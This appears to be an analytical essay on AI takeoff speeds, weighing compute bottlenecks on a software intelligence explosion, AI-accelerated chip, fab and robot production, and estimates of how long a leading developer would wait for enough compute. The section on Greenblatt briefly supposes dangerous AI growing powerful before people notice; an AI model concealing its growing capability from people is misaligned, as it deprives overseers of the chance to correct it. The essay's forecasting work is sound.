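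### Davidson's replies

Davidson thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, which puts the ceiling at 32 or higher. He distrusts the figures from other industries because the ratio of labour to machinery varied only about twofold in those data. In a software-only explosion, the ratio of labour to compute would change by a factor of thousands or millions.

One of his replies is that research needs experiments rather than compute itself, and if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Sceptics answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs matter, and these need more compute as the runs grow. Davidson points out that such experiments have become scarcer over the past ten years, because the largest runs have grown faster than the world's compute. Algorithms kept improving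 anyway, which is good evidence against a very low ρ, though they might have improved faster if large experiments had been more plentiful.

Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But OpenAI was scaling up a method it had already chosen, and small tests are less useful for telling which of several new methods will be best at full size. If Byrnes is right that a superintelligent algorithm would need very little compute, its developers could run full-size experiments and wouldn't have to extrapolate.

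AI researchers could also choose and run experiments better. They could catch errors before a run started, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and compare its results with everything else the lab had learned. Davidson cites a survey in which eight human AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company. Their median answer was six times, though eight guesses are weak evidence. If they are right, the manufacturing figure is too pessimistic, because it implies that even unlimited labour would speed up progress by less than that.

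The LessWrong comments on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* include another historical argument. The ratio of labour to compute in AI has changed by several orders of magnitude. If ρ were well below zero, the scarcer input should have become a severe bottleneck, but it never did. Davidson found this convincing against the simple formula, but less convincing if K counts only experiments close to the largest size.

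Davidson also expects developers to change how they do research. Economists find that labour replaces machinery more easily over long periods than over short ones, perhaps because companies invent new ways to use whatever they have most of. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks, for instance by concentrating on prompts and other improvements that need little compute. This is plausible for methods they can test with little compute, but they would still need the same limited chips to test new ways of training large models.

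Davidson puts the chance of a software-only explosion at 10% to 40%, even with compute bottlenecks. He defines such an explosion as a gain equivalent to 100,000 times as much training compute in less than a year, without more hardware.

### Whether algorithmic gains depend on scale

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) considers whether the fast takeoff in *AI 2027* is possible. It reports that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and confirm, which is another reason to think that fixed compute would slow algorithmic progress.

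Hans Gundlach and colleagues reached a related result in 2025. As Cunningham and colleagues summarise it, algorithms for the main phase of LLM training became about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. Over five years, efficiency would rise nearly 100-fold for the largest models and less than eightfold for small ones. A developer with a fixed set of chips could still use the large-scale improvements it already had, but it would lose the gains from moving to larger models. Those gains have made up much of the measured progress.

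Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute:

> Capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Better algorithms help only until *A* reaches *T*. After that, nothing improves until the developer gets more chips, however good its researchers are.

They also offer a more hopeful explanation for the pattern. Developers expected more compute every year, so they looked for algorithms that would benefit from it. AI researchers with fixed compute would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic groups do today. Nobody knows how many such algorithms remain to be found, so estimates of *r* based on past progress are unreliable for a fixed stock of chips, and probably too high.

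### What automated research has achieved so far

AI already does useful research work, but outsiders can't easily tell how much it speeds up progress. The most striking figures come from the labs themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues collect several. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a survey for a report on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, the company's technical staff said AI made them about four times as productive. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

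These figures probably overstate the effect on research. Writing code is only one part of research, and AI tends to write more lines than a person would. People are also poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. OpenAI's figure measures how much the company uses AI, not what the work achieved, and a share that rose 100-fold may still be small if it started out tiny.

Anthropic also compared AI and human researchers' decisions about what to do next in a project. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. This result is more relevant to experiment compute, because a researcher who makes better choices wastes fewer runs. The labs' published test results are mixed, though. AI usually speeds up a program more than people do in 8 to 40 hours, but it often fails at difficult debugging.

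An outside test suggests that AI working alone stops finding improvements fairly soon. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, based its test on a public contest to train a small language model called NanoGPT as quickly as possible. It estimated that each further 1% gain in speed costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI agents found improvements cheaply at first, but that the agents' gains almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' cost curve comes from a single run. METR also tested only AI working alone, while most researchers use AI as a tool (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*).

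If AI is much better at some kinds of improvement than at others, progress may come in spurts. Suppose AI can improve only the parts of training that use half the compute. Even if those parts no longer needed any compute, training would still need half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work it can check quickly, such as making code run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

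### How close the feedback loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI doesn't yet improve research enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself, although its effect on research is growing. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They estimate from Epoch's data that algorithms must become about 15% more efficient to raise the score by one point. They set the return to research at 1, because both the efficiency of algorithms and the main research inputs have roughly tripled each year. A 15% gain in efficiency then takes about 15% more research effort, so each extra point has to make research at least 15% more productive for the next point to come as quickly.

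The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. If AI has since made them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, their productivity rose about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold rise. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a doubling would mean only about 4% per point.

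The threshold is no more certain than the 9%. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If that is right and research inputs only tripled, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. Progress could then already accelerate by itself if the fourfold figure were right, but not if AI had only doubled productivity. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, so the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones.

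Tadepalli is more optimistic, but his model leaves out experiment compute. In his model, an explosion requires two returns to be above 1. He estimates a return of 3.45 for the range of tasks AI can do, and 1.07 for the amount of research AI can do per unit of compute, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52 for the second. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations, and a strong need for experiments would lower that figure.

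The speed of efficiency gains is by far the largest source of uncertainty in his result. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency gains leads to an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Labs could narrow this range by publishing how much compute they used to train their recent models, because outside estimates have been poor since 2024.

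## Whether advanced AI could speed up chip and data-centre production

Automated researchers could also make the compute stock grow faster by working on chips, fabs and data centres. Forethought, the research group that published Davidson's essay on experiments, describes three feedback loops that would probably start one after another. In the first, AI improves its own software. In the second, it also improves chip technology, so each new chip does more. In the third, AI and robots run the whole industry, from mines to fabs, and use it to build more machines. The software loop starts first because a developer can put new code to work within days. The second has to wait for fabs to make the new chips, and the third for new factories.

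### New chip designs for existing fabs

A better chip design gets more compute from the same wafers and machines. Google already uses AI to lay out parts of its TPUs. An AI that could do all of a chip designer's work might finish in weeks what now takes a team a year or more. If compute per wafer normally rises 30% a year, and AI fits three years of that progress into one, new chips would deliver 2.2 times as much compute per wafer after a year, instead of 1.3 times.

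Even so, the first of these chips would still take about six months to make, and installation would add weeks or months. If simulations had missed a flaw in the chip, the fab would have to remake some of the chip's layers, which could take another few months.

Part of the usual yearly gain also comes from finer manufacturing processes, which a chip designer can't provide. A new design can't increase the supply of high-bandwidth memory either, though it might use the memory better.

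### More working chips from the same machines

AI could raise a fab's yield and reduce its machines' downtime. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an essay by an engineer who builds AI systems for a Samsung fab in the United States, explains that AI can trace a defect to its cause, suggest better machine settings and help prevent faults that would ruin many wafers. Better maintenance might increase output within weeks. But the gain from yield is limited. If 70% of a fab's chips work, raising that to 100% would give it a one-time increase of 43% in working chips.

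Changes to the process take longer because the fab has to test them on real wafers. A new setting at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350. Some faults appear only when a fab is running 1,000 wafers a day, and its sensors may not detect the cause.

According to the engineer, leading-edge fabs have usually needed one to two years of such tests to get a new process working well. If each run takes three months, two years allows eight consecutive runs. AI could analyse the results in minutes and try many settings at once on different wafers, so it might need fewer runs. It would still have to wait three months for each result, unless it could simulate the whole process accurately. The engineer would change the essay's conclusion if AI could do such a simulation, but finds that implausible.

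### Faster construction and permits

AI could probably speed up data-centre construction before fab construction. SpaceXAI's quick work on the first Colossus suggests that much of the usual construction time is avoidable. AI could plan the work, order parts earlier and teach new workers. At a site that already had land, power equipment and chips on order, this might bring capacity online within about six months. But concrete would still take about a month to reach full strength, and the site would still have to wait for any transformers that hadn't arrived.

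Fabs take much longer. Epoch AI reports that American fabs built between 2010 and 2020 took about two and a half years to build. Federal environmental reviews took another four and a half years on average, although Epoch expects them to cause less delay in the current political climate. AI could write a permit application in hours, but officials and courts would still decide when to approve it.

A finished fab also needs lithography machines. The Samsung engineer estimates that an EUV machine takes four to five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation. The first wafers then take about six months to become finished chips. New capacity would therefore take over a year to produce its first chips, even if the building were ready and ASML had every part in stock.

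### Robots that build factories

Robots could eventually do the physical work of building fabs, power plants and more robots, but the world has few suitable robots today. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The current supply of precision gears for their joints would be enough for about 500,000 a year. Building a new robot factory takes six to nine months in China if funding is unlimited, and two years or more in most Western countries.

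Denain and Rivière estimate how many humanoid robots manufacturers could build if demand suddenly became enormous at the end of 2027. They think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. These estimates assume that people manage the expansion and that robots don't help build more robots. Advanced AI might therefore increase production faster, but it would still have to start with the few factories that exist.

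The Samsung engineer argues that robots would make little difference inside a fab. Machines already move and process the wafers, and people mostly do maintenance and repairs. A robot that fitted the wrong seal could cause enormous losses, so chipmakers would test robots for months before using them. Robots seem more useful elsewhere in the supply chain, for instance in building cleanrooms and making parts for ASML.

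The engineer guesses that AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed would, even with capable robots, raise growth in advanced chip capacity from 14% a year to 17% or 18% over the next two or three years. That guess looks too low. Epoch estimates that the world made 53% more leading-edge wafers in 2025 than in 2024 without any such AI, apparently because demand was strong. The two figures may cover different manufacturing processes, but the gap is large.

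### How fast an automated industry could double

Forethought expects much faster growth once automation spreads beyond chip-making. Its essay *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and the robots and factories together could copy themselves about once a year. Finally, machines assemble things on a very small scale.

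Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure for the second stage from official US statistics. Input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other industry, and companion tables record each industry's equipment and buildings. Binder uses these tables and a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it made.

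Growth could be so fast mainly because the economy could reinvest far more. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Extra factories would be useless today because nobody would be free to work in them. Robots would remove that limit, and they would be cheap. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour around the clock pays for itself in about six weeks.

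Binder's technical essays vary the assumptions. The first three estimates in the table come from growth rates in *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1* and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, and the last comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*.

| Assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Today's methods and operating hours, with no construction delays | 15 months |
| The same methods, with machines running almost non-stop | 11 months |
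| Non-stop running, with construction delays | 12 months |
| Half of output goes to consumption | 20 months |
| Methods chosen to suit cheap labour and fast growth | 4–8 months |
| Starting from today's economy (electricity and other utilities) | About 4 years, then about 2 more |

The last row matters most for a takeoff because the other rows describe an economy that already specialises in machinery, metals and construction. Today's economy would have to expand those industries first, and the power supply is especially slow to grow. Even an economy that can eventually double every year would therefore add little to chip production in the first few months. The calculation also covers only the period after AI and robots can do all the work.

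### Whether chip-making could keep up

Binder's figures are for the whole economy, and chip-making might grow more slowly. A reader of *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1* suggested that leading-edge chips could be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that these chips are only a small part of the equipment the economy needs, so building more chip-making capacity could make up for long lead times. The reader doubted that any amount of spending could expand such a complex industry so quickly. Binder accepted that the problem might not show in the tables because they combine chip-making with other kinds of production.

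The American tables are also weak evidence of how quickly ASML, Zeiss and TSMC could expand together, because they date from 2017, before fabs used EUV machines in volume production, and because TSMC makes most leading-edge chips in Taiwan.

A simple formula from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* shows how much a long delay matters. Suppose all new equipment starts working only after a fixed lag:

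> Growth rate = growth rate without the lag × e^(−growth rate × lag)

At a rate of 0.79 a year, output doubles in about 11 months with no lag and in 22 months with a two-year lag. Making the equipment twice as productive would cut the doubling time to about five months with no lag, but only to 15 months with the two-year lag. If fabs keep their present lead times, better equipment alone won't make output double very quickly.

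Some lead times would shrink, however. The essay treats the long waits for turbines and transformers as order backlogs, which shorten when factories make more of this equipment. The slow improvement in fabs' yields is harder to avoid, and the essay counts it among the physical limits that remain even when robots work around the clock.

Regulation could slow growth too. Binder thinks it would struggle to stop an industrial explosion, because a state that banned robots would lose business to its neighbours. This argument is less convincing for leading-edge chips, because every leading-edge fab needs ASML's EUV machines, and export controls already keep those out of China. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review calls the chip supply chain fragile because so many of the world's fabs are in Taiwan. A war or blockade there could cut production for years, even if AI had become very good at designing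 chips.

### Lessons from American war production

The United States increased its aircraft production from about 12,800 in 1940 to 96,300 in 1944, an average growth rate of 66% a year, and the later aircraft were often much larger. Denain and Rivière estimate that growth in fighter production sped up from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year. In the cases they consider most relevant to robots, sudden demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2.

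The car maker Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant near Detroit in the spring of 1941. The plant produced few aircraft in 1942 and did not reach its goal of about one bomber an hour until 1944. Ford had money, government orders and a working design from another company, but it still needed about three years to build the plant, train the workers and solve production problems.

Chip-making resembles this in some ways. A government could guarantee to buy the output, as the American government did during the war, so that manufacturers worry less about building too much. It could also order fabs to make AI chips instead of phone chips. But a car factory can't switch to making EUV mirrors or leading-edge wafers, because it has none of the equipment. Binder's model in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* suggests that conversion would help little even in the wider economy. In the model,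 reusing buildings and machines from other industries brings the first doubling of the power supply forward by a few months at most.

Synthetic rubber may be a closer comparison to chip-making, because the country had to build a new chemical industry. Production grew about 4.65-fold a year, but it started from almost nothing, and the industry took four years to build despite huge government spending. Chip-making starts from a much larger base and is growing quickly. Production of leading-edge wafers rose 53% in 2025, not far below the average growth of wartime aircraft production, so part of the acceleration that a crisis might bring has already happened.

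### "Massive compute automation"

Ryan Greenblatt uses the term "massive compute automation" for a future in which AI greatly expands chip production before it becomes able to take over from humans. The term applies only if TSMC's output is more than ten times what it would otherwise have been. He measures output by the FLOP that all of TSMC's production could provide, so switching wafers from phones to AI doesn't count.

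Such an expansion would probably take years. If AI multiplied TSMC's yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2, as sudden demand did in Denain and Rivière's cases, output would take three to seven years to reach ten times the level implied by its previous trend.

Greenblatt thinks dangerous AI may come sooner because it may not need so many chips. In his scenario for the years before 2030, each leading developer roughly triples its hardware spending annually and algorithms become three to four times as efficient, which together would increase effective compute about tenfold a year. Developers could sustain this for a time by taking over existing chips, while TSMC grew only somewhat faster than before. The effects on the wider economy could then be fairly small, and people might not see how powerful AI was becoming.

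Another participant in the thread objected to part of this argument, in which Greenblatt had seemed to treat a large expansion of chip production as a sign that dangerous AI would come later. The participant replied that extra chips would speed up AI progress, so dangerous AI would arrive sooner if production rose soon. They added that without the expansion, progress should fall below its past trend once developers had used up the existing supply.

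Greenblatt answered that his view did not depend on this point. If dangerous AI doesn't arrive until 2040, for example, companies will have had more time to build fabs, so a huge expansion is more likely to happen before then. He and the other participant can both be right, because building fabs earlier would make dangerous AI arrive sooner, but a world that already has ten times the expected chip output is probably one where such AI turned out to be hard to build. The disagreement does little to weaken Greenblatt's main claim that AI could become dangerous with roughly the chip industry we would have anyway.

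### What the expansion would cost

Once leading developers use most of the world's compute, fourfold yearly growth would require AI capital spending to more than double annually, as Epoch AI estimates. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the steady rate would be:

> 4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1 times as much spending each year

Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1% of the world's yearly output, spending would reach about $3 trillion in 2028, $9 trillion in 2029 and $29 trillion in 2030. Epoch concludes that spending could grow this fast only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. If AI improved chip designs enough to double the compute per dollar every year, spending would only have to double each year.

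GATE, Epoch's model of how AI affects the economy, supports far more investment. The model's optimal investment in 2025 was $25 trillion, a figure Epoch AI calls dubious. At Epoch's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, this would pay for about 570 gigawatts of data centres, 19 times what Dylan Patel expects the world to add in 2026. The factories to supply so much equipment don't exist, so most of the extra money would initially just raise prices.

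Models like GATE don't explicitly include many of the delays that make this impossible, such as the lead times for large chip orders, data centres, power plants and new fabs. Real investors are also more cautious, because they don't know what returns they will get.

An automated economy that doubled every year could double its spending on compute every year without spending a larger share of its output. By Binder's estimates, however, today's economy would need about four years of full automation to double its power supply. Until then, developers would have to fund the expansion with a larger share of an economy that was still growing fairly slowly.

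## Which limit is reached first at different compute requirements

If a takeoff needs no more compute than a leading developer already has, hardware doesn't limit it. If it needs up to about nine times as much, the chips exist, and the limit is how fast the developer can get them from other users. If it needs more than that, the developer has to wait for more chips to be made. The figure of nine is based on OpenAI at the end of 2025, when the world stock of 16 million H100e was 9.2 times Epoch AI's median estimate of OpenAI's compute, 1.74 million H100e.

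A simple formula gives the wait once a developer has used up its headroom:

> Years of waiting = ln(multiple needed ÷ headroom) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor of the stock)

For example, 100 times OpenAI's compute is 10.9 times the world's total stock of compute. The stock would take 2.2 years to grow that much if it tripled every year, and 2.6 years if it grew 2.5-fold a year.

| Multiple of OpenAI's compute | H100e needed | Compared with the 2025 stock | What decides the date | Wait for production at 3-fold growth | At 2.5-fold growth |
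|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.74 million | 11% | No hardware limit | None | None |
| 3 | 5.2 million | 33% | Reassigning chips | None | None |
| 9 | 15.7 million | 98% | Reassigning chips | None | None |
| 30 | 52 million | 3.3 times | Making chips | 1.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 | 174 million | 10.9 times | Making chips | 2.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 1,000 | 1.74 billion | 109 times | Making chips | 4.3 years | 5.1 years |

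A developer in the lower rows meets both limits, because it would have to take over everyone else's chips and then wait for more to be produced.

Even in the second and third rows, marked "None", the chips would take time to arrive. To triple its compute, OpenAI would need about 12 deals the size of Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1, which might be possible in a few months. To reach nine times its compute, it would need about 46, leaving hardly any chips for other users. Long contracts make that very unlikely within a few months.

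Even if OpenAI got every existing chip on the first day of a six-month takeoff and every new one afterwards, it would end up with only about 15 times its original compute. If it could get at most 40% of the stock, it would end up with about six times.

One training run for the learner that is 100,000 times less efficient than the brain would take OpenAI's fleet about 19 months. Finishing it in one month would require 19 times as many chips, slightly more than OpenAI could get in six months under the most generous assumptions. The learner that is 1,000 times less efficient would fit in the first row, since the same fleet could train it in six days.

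### Which assumption matters most

The waits in the table assume that OpenAI gets all the world's chips, including new ones, without delay, and that chips at hundreds of sites work as well as a single fleet. They also assume that the stock of chips grows at a constant rate, that nobody retires any chips, and that algorithms don't improve while OpenAI waits. The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from a takeoff that needs 100 times OpenAI's compute and a stock that grows 2.5-fold a year.

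| Change | Wait for production |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.6 years |
| The stock grows 3.3-fold a year | 2.0 years |
| The stock grows 2.25-fold a year | 2.9 years |
| OpenAI started with 1.25 million H100e | 2.2 years |
| OpenAI started with 2.19 million H100e | 2.9 years |
| Only 12 million H100e were running worldwide | 2.9 years |
| OpenAI can get at most 40% of the stock | 3.6 years |
| Algorithms become three times as efficient each year | 1.2 years |
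| The takeoff needs 30 times OpenAI's compute | 1.3 years |
| The takeoff needs 1,000 times OpenAI's compute | 5.1 years |

The answer depends most on the multiple of compute required. Each tenfold increase in that multiple adds 2.1 to 2.5 years, and nobody knows it to within a factor of ten. If Byrnes is right, it is far below one. At the other extreme, the improvement of 5.5 standard deviations described for Go would require nearly 40,000 times as much effective compute. If all of that came from chips, OpenAI would need about nine years at 2.5-fold growth.

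Errors in the chip counts matter much less. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives ranges that mostly extend about 1.5-fold either side of the central estimate. An error that large in the world's total would change the wait by less than half a year. Using the low or high figure for OpenAI moves the answer by only a few months each way. Those figures are the ends of a 90% range, and Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) describes such ranges as partly guesswork.

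Better algorithms could shorten the wait more than better chip production could. If algorithms kept improving at the historical rate of about threefold a year, the wait would be less than half as long. If automated researchers could double the efficiency of AI software every month or two, as Eth and Davidson guess, they could make up the missing factor of 10.9 in three to seven months. The missing factor of 109 in the 1,000-fold case would take seven to 14 months. In both cases the takeoff would need no new chips if a shortage of compute for experiments didn't slow the researchers down.

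A developer's starting size affects how much compute it has to take from others, but not how long production takes. If an algorithm needs 174 million H100e, a start-up has to wait as long as OpenAI does. But if a start-up with 10,000 H100e needs 100 times as much compute, that is only 1 million H100e, about 6% of the 2025 stock.

As the leading companies grow, they take longer to multiply their compute by the same factor. If OpenAI's compute quadruples again in 2026, to 7 million H100e, while the stock reaches 43 million, its headroom falls from 9.2 to 6.2. Reaching 100 times its new fleet would then take 3.0 years instead of 2.6. But if the takeoff needs a fixed number of chips, each year of growth brings the takeoff closer.

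### The ceiling on a single run

A developer might need its chips for one enormous training run. If all 16 million H100e worked on the same run for three months, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each and 35% utilisation, they would perform:

> 16 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.9 million seconds ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP

That is roughly 90 times the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4, which was the largest published estimate for any training run as of September 2025 and still the largest run known to Epoch AI in July 2026. Nobody has published a training compute estimate for the closed models of 2026. Dylan Patel's figures for the main training phase of Anthropic's Mythos suggest about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the same utilisation, but this total excludes the later phases and uses a guess at the number of chips per megawatt, based on OpenAI's fleet.

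The maximum size of a training run also depends on the number format. An H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, and Epoch AI understands that major labs now widely use 8-bit formats for training. A run entirely in 8-bit arithmetic could therefore reach about 9 × 10²⁸ operations. A nine-month run would triple the 8-bit or 16-bit figure, but it wouldn't finish within a six-month takeoff.

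No developer could come close to this ceiling today, because the chips are spread across too many sites. The 1.5 million H100e at Colossus 2 in November 2026 could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, or eight times the compute used to train Grok 4. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have performed slightly more in the same time. If the largest site kept growing at the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2024, it would match the world's entire 2025 stock of AI compute by late 2028, though the sites now planned suggest slower growth.

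### Davidson's 2023 model

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy includes both speeds in a model of takeoff. He measures takeoff from when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could do all of them. His best guess is that this requires 10,000 times as much effective compute in the largest training run, but he considers anything from 10 to 100 million times as much plausible.

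He divides that compute into four factors:

> Effective compute of the largest run = efficiency of software × FLOP per dollar × world spending on FLOP × fraction of world FLOP in that run

The fraction rises when a developer puts more of the world's existing chips into one run. Spending and FLOP per dollar together determine how much compute the world produces. Davidson assumes that all four factors grow faster once investors and governments "wake up" to what AI could be worth.

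After that, Davidson expects effective compute to grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (fivefold) a year, slowing to about 0.4 (2.5-fold) once the fraction reaches its cap. He says the fraction triples each year, but he also gives its growth rate as 72%. Compounded continuously, 72% is only about a doubling each year, which fits his totals better.

Suppose the fraction has room to rise tenfold, doubling each year. It reaches its cap after a little over three years, by which time effective compute has grown nearly 200-fold. The effect on takeoff depends on how much compute it needs:

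| Increase needed in effective compute | With room to raise the fraction tenfold | With the fraction already at its cap |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 2.9 years | 5 years |
| 10,000-fold | About 8 years | 10 years |

The extra room saves about two years in both cases, but that is a much larger share of the shorter takeoff. Production speed matters less when the gap is small, because the gap may close before the developer reaches the cap. When the gap is large, most of the takeoff time comes after the developer reaches the cap.

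These figures leave out any help from AI. In Davidson's full model, which adds some delays to the simple version, takeoff lasts about 12 years without that help and five with it. In his 10,000 simulations with different inputs, the median takeoff lasted about three years, and a tenth lasted less than ten months. The very fast ones mostly combined a small gap with a lot of room to raise the fraction, or began when AI was already doing much of the research. Davidson found that the compute needed for human-level AI and the size of the gap affected the results most. This agrees with the calculation for OpenAI, where the required multiple matters more than the growth rate.

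If human-level AI is easy to build, takeoff is faster because the gap is probably smaller and the fraction is still low when takeoff begins, so it has room to rise. In 2023, Davidson thought the fraction could rise by three to four orders of magnitude, but that only one or two would remain by 2030. The single-run ceiling suggests that about two orders of magnitude remained at the end of 2025, counting from Grok 4.

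A developer would probably stop well before using all the world's chips in one run. In the model, the largest run uses about 10% of world FLOP a few years after the "wake-up". If training runs have grown fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and the world's stock of chips grows 2.5- to threefold a year, a three-month run will need 10% of that stock sometime between late 2027 and late 2028. After that, training runs could grow only about half as fast unless developers put a larger share of chips into them.

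Davidson seems to have underestimated production. He expected world spending on FLOP to double every three years, and FLOP per dollar to double about as quickly at first. Together, these mean production grows 1.6-fold a year, well below Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Part of the difference may be that AI chips have taken wafers and memory from other products, which could appear in his model as a larger fraction instead of faster production.

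### The AI 2027 compute forecast

The hardware figures behind *AI 2027* come from Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*. He expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. He got this rate by assuming that each year chips of a given size would become 1.35 times as fast and manufacturers would make 1.65 times as much AI chip area, then multiplying the two. He expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit growth in chip area. Their capacity would roughly double each year, but more complicated chips would use up part of the gain.

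His forecast has been close to the measured stock so far:

| End of year | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's running stock, extended at recent growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 million | 5.3 million |
| 2025 | 18 million | 16 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | 43 million (projected) |
| 2027 | 100 million | 109 million (projected) |

The projections assume that additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year. If Dean's figures include chips that buyers had not yet installed, his 2025 forecast is better compared with the roughly 20 million H100e sold by then, which is slightly higher.

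Dean's forecast was close for 2025 because two errors partly canceled out. He started too high and expected growth that was too slow. He estimated that manufacturers shipped 2 million H100e in 2023, including 1.2 million from Nvidia. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for that year add up to 1.1 million for Nvidia and 0.2 million for Google, although they leave out smaller suppliers. Dean then expected the stock to roughly double in 2025, but it tripled.

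He projects that the leading developer's share of the stock grows 1.5-fold a year, so its compute grows about 3.4-fold a year. By the end of 2027 it has 15 to 20 million H100e, or 15% to 20% of the stock. OpenAI's plans imply a similar number. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of the year, and its compute per watt keeps improving as it did in 2024 and 2025, OpenAI would have about 19 million H100e.

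The story's takeoff therefore uses about ten times the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, which is more than its headroom was then. But the leading developer gets the extra compute over two years, mostly because the total stock of chips grows, so it never needs to outbid everyone else for existing chips. At the end, it could still take over roughly five times as much compute as it has. The takeoff's speed comes from software. Dean expects the developer to use only 6% of its compute to run a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. If the software improved less than the story assumes, extra chips could make up for only a small part of the shortfall.

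Dean expected a wafer shortage to slow production after 2027, with the AI chip area made each year growing only 1.25-fold. Because chips would also get faster, the compute added each year would still grow about 1.7-fold. AI used only about 12% of leading-edge wafers in 2025, so this slowdown may come later than he expected.

### Growth without a takeoff

Vladimir Nesov forecast in 2025 that compute would grow much more slowly from around 2028 or 2029 if AI had not become far more useful by then. By his figures, the speed of the largest training systems had been growing about 3.55-fold a year, from the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022 to the Abilene site planned for 2026. The cost of a system was growing 2.35-fold a year.

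He put the cost of Abilene's computing hardware at $22 billion to $28 billion. On the same trend, a system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He thought the first figure barely plausible, and that nobody would pay the second without a major advance in AI. Once spending stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as it got cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. He estimated that training systems would become about 2,000 times as fast between 2022 and 2028, but that the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until 2050. In a later discussion he allowed for spending to grow by 10% a year, which moved that date to about 2045.

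Nesov's system for 2028 would perform 1.5 × 10²² FLOP per second at peak speed, the same as 15 million H100s. If the trend holds until 2028, one developer will be able to buy almost as much computing power as all the AI chips running at the end of 2025 provided together.

The date of the slowdown depends mainly on revenue. Nesov reasoned that if AI became only mildly useful to everyone, the winning companies might each earn about $100 billion a year, as today's technology giants do, which wouldn't be enough to pay for a $770 billion system. If AI could do a large share of human jobs, revenue could be in the trillions. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly near $45 billion by May. This growth makes a $140 billion system in 2028 look more affordable than it did when Nesov wrote, though it is only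 a few months of data from one company.

A plateau in spending would slow the growth of the world's compute stock more gradually than that of the largest system. The last table shows how long the stock would take, from the end of 2025, to reach 100 and 1,000 times OpenAI's compute. In the cases where spending stops growing, each year's additions are still 1.4 times the previous year's because chips get cheaper.

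| Chip production | 174 million H100e | 1.74 billion H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year | 2.4 years | 5.0 years |
| Dean's forecast, with wafers limiting growth after 2027 | 2.7 years | 6.7 years |
| Spending stops growing after 2028 | 2.4 years | 6.7 years |
| Spending stops growing after 2026 | 3.6 years | 9.8 years |

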